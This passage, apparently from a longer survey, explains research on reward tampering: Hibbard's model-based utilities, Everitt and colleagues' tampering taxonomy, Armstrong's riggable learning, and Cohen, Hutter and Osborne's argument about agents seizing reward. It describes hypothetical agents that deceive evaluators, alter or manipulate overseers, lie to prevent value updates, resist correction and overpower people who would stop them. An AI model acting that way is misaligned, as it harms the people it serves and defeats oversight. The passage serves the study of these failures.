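Robin Lee Powell, another member of the list, raised a different objection to the six-point version, which was that the AI would find people's pleasure centers and leave them switched on. The people would be real, so even a perfect recognizer would not prevent this.

Hibbard replied that he had already dealt with this in a 2005 paper, in which the AI looks for expressions of long-term life satisfaction instead of immediate pleasure. He also asked why an AI that understood people as well as Powell did would do something to them that Powell could see they wouldn't want. Powell answered, "Because *I* care about what people say they want," whereas the AI would care only about what made them happy. He said that if it had to produce life satisfaction, it would latch on to people's "satisfaction centers" instead. Hibbard (2006) replied that we recognize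 people as satisfied with their lives if they are active, have love and meaningful work, and enjoy intelligent conversation, and that the AI would recognize them the same way. He added that it would also consider what people say, because that is an important part of how they express their emotions.

Powell had the stronger argument. Hibbard's definition rules out leaving people in a permanent stupor, but an AI could still alter them to be content with far less while staying sociable and busy. They would say they were happy and would pass Hibbard's test. Their satisfaction would be real, and providing it would require much less from the AI.

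### The error Hibbard admitted

Six years later, Hibbard accepted this. The 2008 version of his idea was a social contract requiring any mind that wanted much more than normal human intelligence to value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, he wrote that an AI built this way would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He added that this "true error" made the argument about smiley faces moot.

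The two errors are in different parts of the reward channel. Tiny faces exploit a recognizer that accepts fakes, whereas altering people works even if the recognizer is perfect. A better recognizer might make alteration more likely. While molecular faces count as smiles, the AI has little reason to involve real people, because the faces are probably easier to make than contented humans. A recognizer that counts only real people removes that option and leaves altering them as the remaining shortcut.

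In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard illustrated the problem with a drawing of an AI that is rewarded for helping a person and then operates on the person's brain so that the rewards come whether it helps or not. He called this another form of wireheading. It is overseer manipulation in the narrower sense, because the AI has changed the person, and the signal still measures the person's satisfaction accurately.

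An AI rewarded for human happiness would have reason to keep a plan to alter people secret, or to change them so gradually that they didn't notice. Most people would be horrified to learn of the plan beforehand, and their unhappiness would lower the AI's reward even if they couldn't stop it. Once altered, they would be sincerely content, and the AI would no longer have anything to hide from them. The book does warn that people might not realize that a manipulative AI was the source of their troubles.

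### Model-based utility functions

By the time he made this admission, Hibbard had published a solution to a different problem, Ring and Orseau's delusion box. He got the idea by thinking about his own motives. His dogs were out of sight, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and was glad that they were reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs in his mental model of the world rather than any picture of them, so he had a reason to avoid delusions that would make the model wrong.

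An agent with a model-based utility function works similarly. It first learns a model *q* of its environment, which is the program that best explains its history, with a preference for shorter programs. The model has internal variables, and one of the cleaning robot's might represent whether the floor is clean. The designers define utility in terms of these variables:

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

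Here *h* is the history of the agent's actions and observations, *z* is one possible history of the model's internal states, and *u<sub>q</sub>*(*h*, *z*) is the utility if *z* happened. The agent can't observe *z* directly, so it weights the utility of each possible *z* by its probability.

Suppose the robot is 70% sure that the floor is clean, and its utility is 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one, so its expected utility is 0.7. It could raise this to nearly 1 by looking at the floor and cleaning up any dirt it saw. Taping a photograph of a clean floor over its camera would leave its expected utility at 0.7, because the history includes the robot's own actions, and the robot knows where the picture came from. A robot rewarded for seeing a clean floor would receive a reward of 1 from the photograph.

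Hibbard worked through two small examples, which the book repeats. In the simpler one, the environment has a true-or-false variable that behaves like a coin tossed every fourth step and left alone in between. The agent tries to predict the variable's value at the next step. It can also replace its observation of the variable with one it chooses, and this ability serves as a delusion box.

During an initial training period, the agent only has to learn about its environment. It discovers that if it covers its view for a step or two and then uncovers it, the coin is still as it was. Something other than the picture must be storing the coin's position, so the agent's model needs separate variables for what it sees and for the coin. When training ends, the agent switches to its permanent utility function, which is 1 if its prediction matches the coin and 0 otherwise.

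Hibbard calculated that an agent that watches the coin can predict it correctly on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, for an average utility of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If the agent permanently replaces its view, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5. If the utility function instead referred to what the agent sees, the agent could show itself whatever it had predicted and would always be right.

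| What the prediction has to match | Watching the coin | Replacing the view |
|---|---|---|
| The coin in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| The picture the agent sees | 0.875 | 1 |

A model-based utility function removes the motive for self-delusion, because the agent knows that a fake picture doesn't change the actual coin. But the agent could still look at the coin only once after each toss and watch fake pictures for the other three steps without losing any utility. Hibbard noted that if the environment were deterministic, an agent that had learned an accurate model would have no reason to keep observing it. He thought this wouldn't matter in practice because our universe is not deterministic.

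A bigger difficulty is telling the agent which variable to care about. In the example, the designers specify "the environment variable that is observed", and only one variable fits. Hibbard admitted that a specification could match nothing in the learned model, or several things, but expected designers of more complex agents to know enough about the environment to avoid this. That expectation is easier to justify for a coin than for another of his examples, a utility function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy. It also assumes that designers can answer Yudkowsky's complaint that AIXI's hypotheses have no fixed part they could identify as a clean floor. And if the model is wrong, the agent may do something disastrous without any self-delusion, as in Hibbard's example of mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

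### Omohundro on counterfeit utility

In *The basic AI drives*, Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would tend to avoid fooling themselves, unless their builders explicitly counteracted this tendency. He expected self-improving systems to come to represent their goals as utility functions, and almost all of them to protect these functions from modification and their measurements of utility from corruption. He called the false gains from a corrupted measurement "counterfeit utility".

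The reasoning is the same as in Dewey's answer to Welch, but it applies to the camera as well as the utility function. A robot whose goal is a clean floor expects that the floor would end up dirty if its camera were corrupted.

This doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau, because a reward of 1 produced by tampering isn't counterfeit to a reward maximizer. Omohundro allowed for some exceptions, but reward maximizers are a large one, since they include AIXI. His argument works for agents that already care about the state of the world, and model-based utility functions are a way to build such agents. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* makes the same division. It sets reward maximizers aside and considers only AIs whose utility functions value states of affairs.

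Omohundro's argument also resembles Yudkowsky's from 2002, because in both the agent uses its current goals to judge changes to itself. An agent that refuses to corrupt its measurements for this reason may also refuse to let people correct its goals.

Hibbard disliked the word "drives" because he thought it suggested motives that compete with the utility function. In his 2014 book, he wrote that an agent will spy on people, lie to them or manipulate them only if this increases its utility. Whether a model-based agent deceives people therefore depends on how they figure in its utility function.

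### Why a goal about the world can reward altering people

A model-based utility function doesn't stop an agent from altering people, because people are part of the world. Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a 2012 conference paper, showed how the problem arises. Suppose the agent has an accurate model of the world and wants people to be satisfied. It can predict a possible future, ask its model of each person to rate that future from 0 to 1, and average the ratings. Hibbard wrote a person's rating as

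$$u_d(z')(h_d(z'))$$

where *d* is the person, *z′* is the possible future, *h<sub>d</sub>*(*z′*) is what happens to the person in it, and *u<sub>d</sub>*(*z′*) represents the values the person has by then. Since *z′* appears twice, the agent can get a higher rating either by improving what happens to the person or by changing the person's values.

Suppose the owner rates an evening with a clean floor at 0.9 and one with a dirty floor at 0.2. If the robot alters the owner to love dust, the owner will rate the dirty floor at 1. The robot prefers this to cleaning, and it is not deluded, because its model correctly represents both the dirty floor and the owner's delight.

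Hibbard's remedy was to replace the first *z′* with *z*<sub>0</sub>, the state of the world when the acting agent is created:

$$u_d(z_0)(h_d(z'))$$

The robot now judges the future by how the owner, as they were at the start, would rate it. The unaltered owner rates the dirty floor 0.2, however much the altered owner would enjoy it, so the robot cleans. Hibbard also kept the list of people whose ratings count constant, because otherwise the agent could create new people who were easier to please.

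The agent still needs accurate models of people before it can safely act, and building those takes a powerful AI. Hibbard therefore divided the work between two agents. The first learns a model of the world from the interactions of many simpler AIs, each of which talks to one person, and reports that model. The second uses the model to choose actions. Hibbard proved that the first agent would report its model accurately and do nothing else, because it doesn't predict the effects of its report. The proof covers only that agent. For the simpler AIs, Hibbard argued informally in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that none can learn a model of human society and use it to manipulate people on a large scale, because each communicates with one person and never with the other AIs.

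Hibbard acknowledged that he couldn't prove the second agent would avoid all unintended behavior. He also called the whole arrangement "intrusive and manipulative", though he thought this likely with any superhuman AI. But he argued that the agent wouldn't cause human extinction, because every sane person gives extinction nearly the lowest possible rating.

The way the second agent collects ratings allows a familiar kind of deception. It shows a simulated person the future through an interactive tour of a short period at the end, and Hibbard acknowledged that the person only visualizes this future and doesn't live through it. A robot that chose actions by such ratings could get a high rating from a simulation of its owner by planning to sweep the dust under the sofa, where the tour was unlikely to go, and it would then do so in the owner's real home.

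### Keeping up with people's values

Having the agent judge the future by people's present values protects those values from the agent, but the agent then keeps serving them after people change their minds. Hibbard thought this was the greater risk, and asked in the book whether we would want our world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. He concluded that the agent must periodically relearn people's values and redefine its utility function.

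Yudkowsky's 2002 objection applies here too. Each update replaces the agent's current goals with slightly different ones, and the result may be bad by the standard of the current goals. Hibbard recognized in 2014 that such an agent might act to remove the updates from its own design, a problem he called "motivated value selection", crediting the term to Armstrong. He proposed to avoid it with an agent that models itself.

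Besides removing the updates, an agent that foresees that its next utility function will depend on what people value might protect its present goals by keeping people's values as they are. The robot whose owner is starting to care more about quiet than clean floors could talk the owner out of this change before the next update. It would be manipulating its overseer to prevent a change of values, whereas the AI in Hibbard's 2012 admission did so to cause one. Everitt and colleagues later examined similar incentives in agents that learn their goals from human feedback.

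## Everitt and colleagues (2016–2021) on kinds of reward tampering

An agent that keeps relearning what people want, as Hibbard proposed, can gain by influencing what they teach it. Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and several co-authors worked on this problem between 2016 and 2021, along with the older problem of agents that seize their own reward signal. They began with a model of wireheading alone, but by 2021 they treated interference with machinery and influence over people's feedback as separate problems. Some of their remedies for one do not address the other.

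### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter illustrated wireheading in 2016 with an agent that plays chess for a reward of 1 when it wins and −1 when it loses. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one alters its sensors so that they always report 1. They proposed that the agent should instead treat the reward as evidence about which positions are good, and then aim for those positions. This is a version of Dewey's value learner.

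The agent has two sets of beliefs. *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that it will receive reward *r* in state *s*, including the effects of any tampering. *C*(*u*) is the probability that *u* is the true utility function. When the agent receives *r* in state *s*, it discards every candidate that would have given *s* a different value:

$$C(u\mid s,r)=\frac{C(u)\,[u(s)=r]}{\sum_{u'}C(u')\,[u'(s)=r]}$$

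The square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false.

This change alone does not make the agent behave any differently from an ordinary reward maximizer, because all the remaining candidates give *s* the value *r*, so the agent's expected utility always equals its reward.

Suppose the chess agent is considering two utility functions. Both assign 0 to a neutral position, but *u*<sub>1</sub> assigns −1 to a loss and *u*<sub>2</sub> assigns 1. The agent correctly believes that *u*<sub>1</sub> is more likely, with a probability of 2/3. It could lose on purpose and fix its sensor at 1. Only *u*<sub>2</sub> fits a reward of 1 for losing, so the agent would then be certain that losing was the goal. It foresees this and values the plan at 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position.

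Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to let the agent take only "consistency preserving" actions. An action qualifies if, for every reward *r* and every state *s* that the action might lead to,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s),\qquad C(r\mid s)=\sum_u C(u)\,[u(s)=r]$$

The condition requires the chance of receiving a reward to equal the chance that the reward is correct. If the agent loses with its sensor fixed at 1, it is certain to receive 1 but thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that 1 is correct, so the condition rules this plan out. The condition allows losing with the sensor intact, but that is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

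They proved that for an agent restricted in this way, the value of an action *a* reduces to

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The agent's calculation no longer includes the reward, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with it. It can still learn from rewards, but it can't plan to push its own beliefs in a chosen direction. Everitt and Hutter compared this to looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge shouldn't tell you whether there is milk inside, though seeing the milk should. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes breaks this rule because it pushes your belief in a direction you chose.

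One advantage is that designers don't have to list the actions that count as wireheading, though they must supply a *C* that agrees with *B* whenever the signal is accurate. They could perhaps do this by working backwards from a few states where they are sure of the signal. In a small simulation with ten candidate utility functions, two such states were enough. The ordinary reward maximizer always went to a state where its sensor was stuck at the maximum of 3. The restricted agent avoided these states, and under most settings its permitted actions involved no tampering at all.

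The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and it doesn't rule out accidental tampering. (The paper lists two kinds of tampering that the condition supposedly allows in the chess example, fixing the reward at 0 and swapping 1 with −1. By the paper's own definition, the condition allows them only in the neutral position, where the reward would be 0 anyway.) Another danger is that one of the candidate utility functions might value a high sensor reading for its own sake. Every reward the agent receives will fit that function, whether or not the agent has tampered.

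### The corrupted reward channel

In 2017, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, allowed the reward to go wrong for any reason at all. Their model adds a corruption function *C<sub>s</sub>* to ordinary reinforcement learning (this *C* has nothing to do with the beliefs above). It turns the true reward for a state into the one the agent observes:

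$$\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s))$$

In an uncorrupted state, *C<sub>s</sub>* leaves the reward unchanged. If standing in the shower short-circuits a house robot's sensor, *C<sub>s</sub>* turns every reward in the shower into 1. The same equation describes an agent that hijacks its reward channel, one that misinterprets a person's actions, and a boat-racing program that learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, losing every race. The paper's introduction also includes supervisors who have been deceived or improperly influenced. The model treats both wireheading and overseer manipulation as corruption and cannot distinguish them.

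With no limit on how the reward can be corrupted, no agent can do well in every environment. Everitt and colleagues measured performance by regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with one that knew its environment from the start. Any agent's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum possible regret.

Their next result weakens the case for the 2016 remedy. They considered an agent that treats the observed reward purely as evidence and tries to maximize the true reward. Even if only two states can be corrupt and many others are good, this agent can end up permanently in a corrupt state because it cannot tell which readings are false. They concluded that using reward as evidence is "no magic bullet". The 2016 agent avoided this problem because Everitt and Hutter assumed that the signal would be accurate unless the agent deliberately interfered with it. That assumption fails for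 the house robot, which can step into the shower without knowing that anything is wrong.

It would help if the robot could learn about the shower while standing somewhere else. Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, and the agent can get readings for both states from either one. If the readings from both places say that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1, the agent can trust them, because if either value were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt. An ordinary reinforcement learner gets a reading for each state only while it is in that state. From the same values, it can't rule out that both states are worth 0, or that both are worth 1.

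More generally, if at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward from reports it receives in one state known to be safe, or in more than 2*q* states, since most of those reports will then be correct. This works when the error depends on where the agent is. For example, a person in the kitchen can tell the robot that showering is worthless, but if the robot has changed that person's tastes, it will get the same wrong answer in every room. Everitt and colleagues accepted that errors in human judgment probably need different assumptions.

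For agents that can't check their rewards, they suggested choosing at random among all the states with high observed rewards rather than picking the highest. They tested this on a grid where several goal squares were truly worth 0.9 and one corrupt square showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. A standard learner averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. The randomizing agents observed about as much reward, but their true reward averaged between 0.67 and 0.77. Their true reward varied a lot between runs, presumably because the random choice sometimes fell on the corrupt square. Randomizing leaves false rewards attractive but makes the agent less likely to settle on one, provided that high-reward states that are truly valuable outnumber corrupt ones.

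### Reading a motive off a diagram

In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues divided reward tampering by its target, which can be the function that computes the reward, the human feedback that trains this function, or the information the function receives. An agent tampers when it changes its objective to fit the world instead of changing the world to fit its objective. The boat going in circles was not tampering, because it exploited a badly chosen objective without changing it.

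Everitt and colleagues considered isolating or encrypting the reward function, but expected a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defenses. They therefore looked for designs that give the agent no incentive to tamper, and used causal influence diagrams to check them. In these diagrams, squares are the agent's decisions, circles are other events or facts, and diamonds are the quantities the agent tries to maximize. A solid arrow means that one thing affects another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what information is available to the agent when it makes that decision.

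To find out whether the agent has a motive to tamper with some item *X*:

1. Look for a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to *X*. If there is none, the agent can't affect *X*.
2. Look for a path from *X* to a reward. If there is none, the agent has no reason to affect *X*.
3. Check whether any path from *X* to a reward avoids the agent's own later actions. If one does, the agent has a motive to control *X*. If they all pass through its later actions, it only wants *X* to be informative.

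The cleaning robot has a motive to control its owner's verdict if the verdict leads directly to reward:

*robot's action → owner's verdict → reward*

Now suppose the reward depends on the floor itself, and the verdict only helps the robot decide what to clean next:

*robot's action → owner's verdict → robot's next action → floor → reward*

The robot now has an incentive to get an accurate verdict, because a false one would send it to clean the wrong thing. Most of the paper's remedies likewise cut the direct path from the item to the reward.

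Everitt and colleagues treated incentives as a guide to what agents will do as they become more capable, but noted that an actual system's behavior also depends on how its designers train it. They also assumed that the agent understands the general structure of its environment.

### Tampering with the reward function

The paper's running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there but no rocks. The reward at step *t* is

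$$R_t=\Theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in goal area})+\Theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in goal area})$$

The two parameters start at 1 and −1, but each has a square on the grid that flips its sign whenever the agent steps there. If the grid has one diamond and three rocks, the agent can get a reward of at most 1 without flipping either sign. If it flips the rock parameter and pushes everything into the goal area, it gets 4, while the user would score the result −2.

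The remedy is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function. A standard agent scores a future state *S<sub>k</sub>* with the function that will apply then, *R*(*S<sub>k</sub>*; Θ<sub>*k*</sub>). The modified agent uses *R*(*S<sub>k</sub>*; Θ<sub>*t*</sub>), where *t* is the present, so it rejects the plan to flip the parameter, which it values at −2. Everitt and colleagues traced the idea to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, and it is essentially Dewey's answer to Welch stated as a design rule.

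For this to work, the agent must be able to use the actual reward function to evaluate any state it imagines. If it instead learned a model of the reward from experience, then after wandering over the flipping squares a few times it would learn that flipping brings more reward, and would start to plan for it.

The design also needs a rule for what the agent expects to do if its reward function changes later. Everitt and colleagues described two options, named after time inconsistency (TI), the tendency to make plans that one's later self won't follow:

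- A TI-aware agent foresees that a new reward function would make it behave differently. Since this would be bad by its current function, it protects that function from accidents and intruders, but also from its owner.
- A TI-unaware agent plans as if it will follow its current function forever. It has no reason to resist an update, or to protect the function. It will walk straight across the flipping squares if they are on the shortest route.

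A TI-unaware agent can also do lasting damage without tampering. In the paper's example, such an agent can start a diamond-making process that nobody will be able to stop. It predicts that the user wants only a million diamonds and will try to change its reward function after that, but it starts the process anyway because its current function rewards every diamond.

### Tampering with the inputs

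An agent can feed false information to the reward function without changing it. In another version of the grid, the agent and the reward function share a view of the nine squares in and around the agent's position. One special square adds a fake diamond to this view, and the fake moves with the agent. The agent's best plan is to memorize the way to the goal area, cover all nine squares of the view with fake diamonds, and walk there blind. If the reward function had its own view, the agent could cover that one and still see where it was going. Everitt and colleagues put Ring and Orseau's delusion box in this class.

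Judging plans by the current reward function doesn't help, because that function already gives full reward for fake diamonds. Designers can fix this by basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world, as in Hibbard's model-based utility functions, so that diamonds the agent knows to be fake earn nothing. The agent also has no reason to tamper with those beliefs, because it chooses actions by what it now believes will happen, and giving itself false beliefs would not put diamonds in the goal area. Designers still face Hibbard's problem of identifying the part of the agent's model that represents diamonds rather than pictures of diamonds, and that part may change as the agent learns.

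In the only example in this class that the paper labels as real, an agent that was supposed to grasp an object placed its hand so that it seemed to a human evaluator to be holding the object. The evaluator's judgment was the reward function, so this is equivalent to sweeping dust under the sofa. Model-based rewards would deal with it only if designers could turn that judgment into a program that reads the agent's beliefs. An evaluator who has to rely on a camera image can still be fooled.

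### Tampering with human feedback

A reward model is a program that learns from people's feedback how to compute an agent's reward. If people keep giving feedback while the agent works, they can correct the model's mistakes, but the agent can also influence what the model learns.

The paper's examples are mostly imaginary. A robot that finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds tells its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy luxury in the afterlife, then asks which they want. Another agent invents a drug that makes its user approve of anything, and a third implants false memories of its good deeds. The class also includes an AI that runs a city and discovers it can submit citizens' preferences itself, and a robot that bangs its head against a wall to press the feedback button there. These last two are wireheading because they bypass people, whereas the first three are overseer manipulation.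 The afterlife story and the false memories are deceptive, but the drug could work on a user who knew what it was.

An appendix gives a small numerical example. The user is equally likely to prefer rocks or diamonds, and an expert has truthfully told the agent that the user prefers diamonds. The agent has two actions left. It can try to collect a rock, which always succeeds, or a diamond, which succeeds 25% of the time. It can also consult a fool, who always answers "rocks". A standard agent gets a reward of 1 each time it collects the item named in the latest feedback.

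If it tries for diamonds twice, it expects 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it asks the fool and then collects a rock, it gets 0 + 1 = 1, so it asks the fool. Three modified agents value the same plans differently:

| Agent | What decides the reward | Try for diamonds twice | Ask the fool, then collect a rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The latest feedback | 0.5 | 1 |
| TI-unaware | The feedback it has now | 0.5 | 0 |
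| Direct | The user's actual preference | 0.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | The feedback it would have received under a safe policy | 0.5 | 0 |

The standard agent gains more from asking the fool when it has more actions left. With 100 left, it would expect a reward of 25 from diamonds and 99 from asking the fool once and then collecting rocks. It influences its reward only by choosing whom to ask, without lying to or threatening anybody.

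The TI-unaware agent has no reason to seek out the fool, because it ignores the effect of future feedback. But if it runs into the fool, it will treat the fool's feedback as true, so designers have to make sure that honest feedback is much more common. A TI-aware agent would also refuse to visit the fool, but for a worse reason, which is to keep its reward function from changing. In a version of the grid where the expert and the fool both chase the agent, the TI-aware agent runs from both. Once one of them catches it, it runs only from the other.

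In the direct approach, which Everitt and colleagues call uninfluenceable reward modeling, the reward depends on the user's true preferences, which the agent can only infer. The agent knows that the fool says "rocks" whatever the truth is, so it learns nothing from the answer. It wants its user to remain able to give feedback, because it needs that feedback to infer the user's preferences.

But designers must specify how likely each piece of feedback is, given the user's preferences and the situation, including situations in which the agent has tampered with the feedback. The agent can't learn these probabilities from data alone, because it never finds out what the true preferences were. If the designers mistakenly describe the expert and the fool as equally reliable, the agent may consult both and average their answers.

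In the counterfactual approach, the agent predicts what feedback it would have received if it had followed a policy known to be safe. Suppose the safe policy keeps to the left half of the grid, where only the expert lives. The agent scores its actual results by what the expert would have told it there, so it can't change the score by interacting with the fool. Designers have less to specify about tampered feedback, but they need a policy that is safe and an agent that can accurately predict events that never took place.

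### Rigging the lesson

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when an agent can influence what it learns about its own goal. Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. The child will earn a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" but only 1 if it is "doctor", because that goal is harder to achieve.

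They defined two properties that a learning process might have:

- It is **unriggable** if the agent's behavior can't change the reward function that it expects, on average, to end up with. If *e*(*h*) is the average reward function after a complete history *h*, then Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *P*(*h* | π) *e*(*h*) must be the same for every policy π. This must also hold from any point partway through.
- It is **uninfluenceable** if facts about the environment settle which reward function is right, and the agent merely discovers them. Formally, *P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> *P*(*R* | μ) *P*(μ | *h*), where *R* is a reward function and μ is an environment the agent might be in.

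Whether the child's question has these properties depends on the parents:

| What the child expects | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Yes | No |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | No | No |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals the same fact. If their answers are independent, the child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so it can't make banking more likely by choosing whom to ask. But if the answers happen to differ, the goal depends on which parent the child asks, so there was no fact about the goal to discover. In the last case, the child can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask, and it asks the mother.

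The child will even give up points to do this. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both the banker goal and the doctor goal. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point it would get after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues proved that any riggable process can lead to this kind of waste if the reward functions are suitably relabeled.

An agent may also avoid learning. In one of their simulations, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asked them, its reward was an even mixture of the two goals. It went straight for a pile of money without asking and counted this as half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step, or 4.9. Under the reward its parents would have given it, it earned −0.1 and could have earned 0.9.

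An unriggable process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to get the reward if the other side wins instead. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent still makes the switch, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning. An uninfluenceable process would not let it do this.

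The child influences its goal only by choosing whom to ask, but the definitions apply to any method of influence. If the child could get the father to say "banker" by lying about its exam results or throwing a tantrum, the process would be riggable in the same way. The best method would depend on each one's drawbacks and chance of success.

Both the direct and counterfactual approaches count as uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrated the counterfactual approach with the example of an envelope. An agent told to maximize whatever reward function someone writes in the envelope an hour from now will write in a function of its own. The agent gains nothing by doing this if it must instead maximize the function that someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on.

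This protection is hard to combine with human control. Armstrong and colleagues thought a learning process that people can modify while it runs would almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### Remedies that leave people exposed

A robot with no interest in altering its wire, its reward program or its camera can still have a reason to lie to its owner. Suppose the robot is TI-aware, judges its plans by its current reward function, and uses model-based rewards. Its function gives 1 for every evening with a clean floor, and it has 1,000 evenings left. The owner now cares more about quiet and plans to install a new function that will stop the robot from vacuuming. The robot's future after the update is worth 0 by its current function. If pretending that the new function is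 already installed has a 50% chance of preventing the update, the lie has an expected value of 500. A TI-unaware robot would expect no gain from lying, because it plans as if it will go on cleaning anyway.

An agent with model-based rewards can have a motive to manipulate people even when there is no update for it to resist. If the goal includes the owner's satisfaction, the robot may alter the owner, as Hibbard found. If feedback still trains the reward function, the robot may be indifferent to fake diamonds but still try to persuade its user that rocks are better than diamonds.

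The 2016 condition is harder to classify, because Everitt and Hutter's model does not allow for a mistaken or frightened principal. If we add one, the condition should block threats, since a robot that expects its terrified owner to press the button for a filthy floor is nearly certain of a reward that it thinks is probably wrong. The condition might not block hiding dust. Suppose the designers worked out *C* from evenings they believed to be honest, but the owner never looked under the sofa on those evenings. The robot may then have concluded that dust under the sofa is fine. It expects a press and believes the press is correct, so the condition lets it carry on.

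The direct and counterfactual approaches come closest to removing both motives, as long as their demanding assumptions hold. An agent of either type has no motive to bias what its owner tells it, but it does want to know more. It could ask sensible questions, but it could also read the owner's diary or interrogate the owner all night. These approaches don't protect the wire or the camera by themselves, so designers would have to combine them with the other remedies, which Everitt and colleagues thought was possible. Where a motive to tamper remains, the agent may also want power over anyone who could undo the tampering, as Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in 2022.

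## Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) on agents that people could stop

A robot that has taped down its reward button needs the tape to stay in place, but people can remove it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne built an argument on this in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, a 2022 paper in AI Magazine. They listed six assumptions under which an advanced agent would take control of its reward and overpower anyone who might interrupt it. Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, defended the assumptions in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, and went through them on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He wrote in the essay that an agent that met the assumptions and planned for the long term would cause everyone to die.

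### The box and the camera

The paper's main example leaves out most of the usual difficulties with reward. The designers have a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number is always right, so nobody has to judge the world or write down what makes it good. The designers point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

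The agent has to learn how its actions affect the reward, because nobody can give it a program for the real world as they could give it the rules of chess. Cohen describes two hypotheses that fit everything it has seen so far:

- In the **distal model**, the reward equals the number on the box.
- In the **proximal model**, the reward equals the number the camera sees.

An agent that believes the distal model will try to improve the world, since that is the only way to raise the number on the box, but one that believes the proximal model could get the same reward from a piece of paper with a 1 written on it.

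The agent can find out which model is right by holding up the paper while the box displays, say, 0.4. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent gets 1, because the reward reaches it through the camera.

Ring and Orseau had assumed that an agent would explore enough to become convinced it had a delusion box. In Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's example of the box and camera, the agent has a reason to explore, because it has two explanations of its reward and could gain a lot by learning which is correct.

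### The six assumptions

| Assumption | Step it supports | An agent that might escape it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | It thinks of both explanations of its reward | One that wins at chess without considering where reward comes from |
| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | It considers running a test | One that expects anything unfamiliar to go badly |
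| 3. It has no large initial bias against the proximal model | It takes that model seriously enough to test | One that has only ever seen chessboards |
| 4. The test is possible and cheap | It runs the test and adopts the proximal model | One that counts only the next few rewards |
| 5. If no theoretical argument could rule an achievement out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | Some plan would give it secure control of its reward | One sealed in a room |
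| 6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game, if winning is possible | People fail to stop the plan | One not much cleverer than people |

Whether the agent gives the proximal model much weight depends on its surroundings. For an agent that has only played chess, "the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes a planet, a computer on it and a memory cell in the computer. Under AIXI's weighting, 30 extra bits would make the longer hypothesis about a billion times less likely. But an agent that works in the real world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the hypothesis that its reward comes from one of them takes few extra bits.

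One of the podcast's hosts suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would need some signal for this, such as a button. The agent could then suppose that reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis is slightly longer, so enough such tricks might make the agent dismiss it. Cohen thought the idea was worth studying.

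Whether a test is worthwhile depends on the horizon. Let *p* be the probability the agent gives to the proximal model, *h* the reward per step from honest work and *N* the number of steps left. Suppose that the test costs one step's reward, and that if the proximal model is right, the agent can get 1 at every later step. Testing then pays when

$$p(1-h)(N-1)>h$$

If *h* is 0.6 and *p* is 0.1, the agent should test whenever it has more than 16 steps left. If *p* is one in a billion, it needs about 1.5 billion steps left. The inequality assumes that the agent will be free to use what it learns, so a test is worth less if people would stop it.

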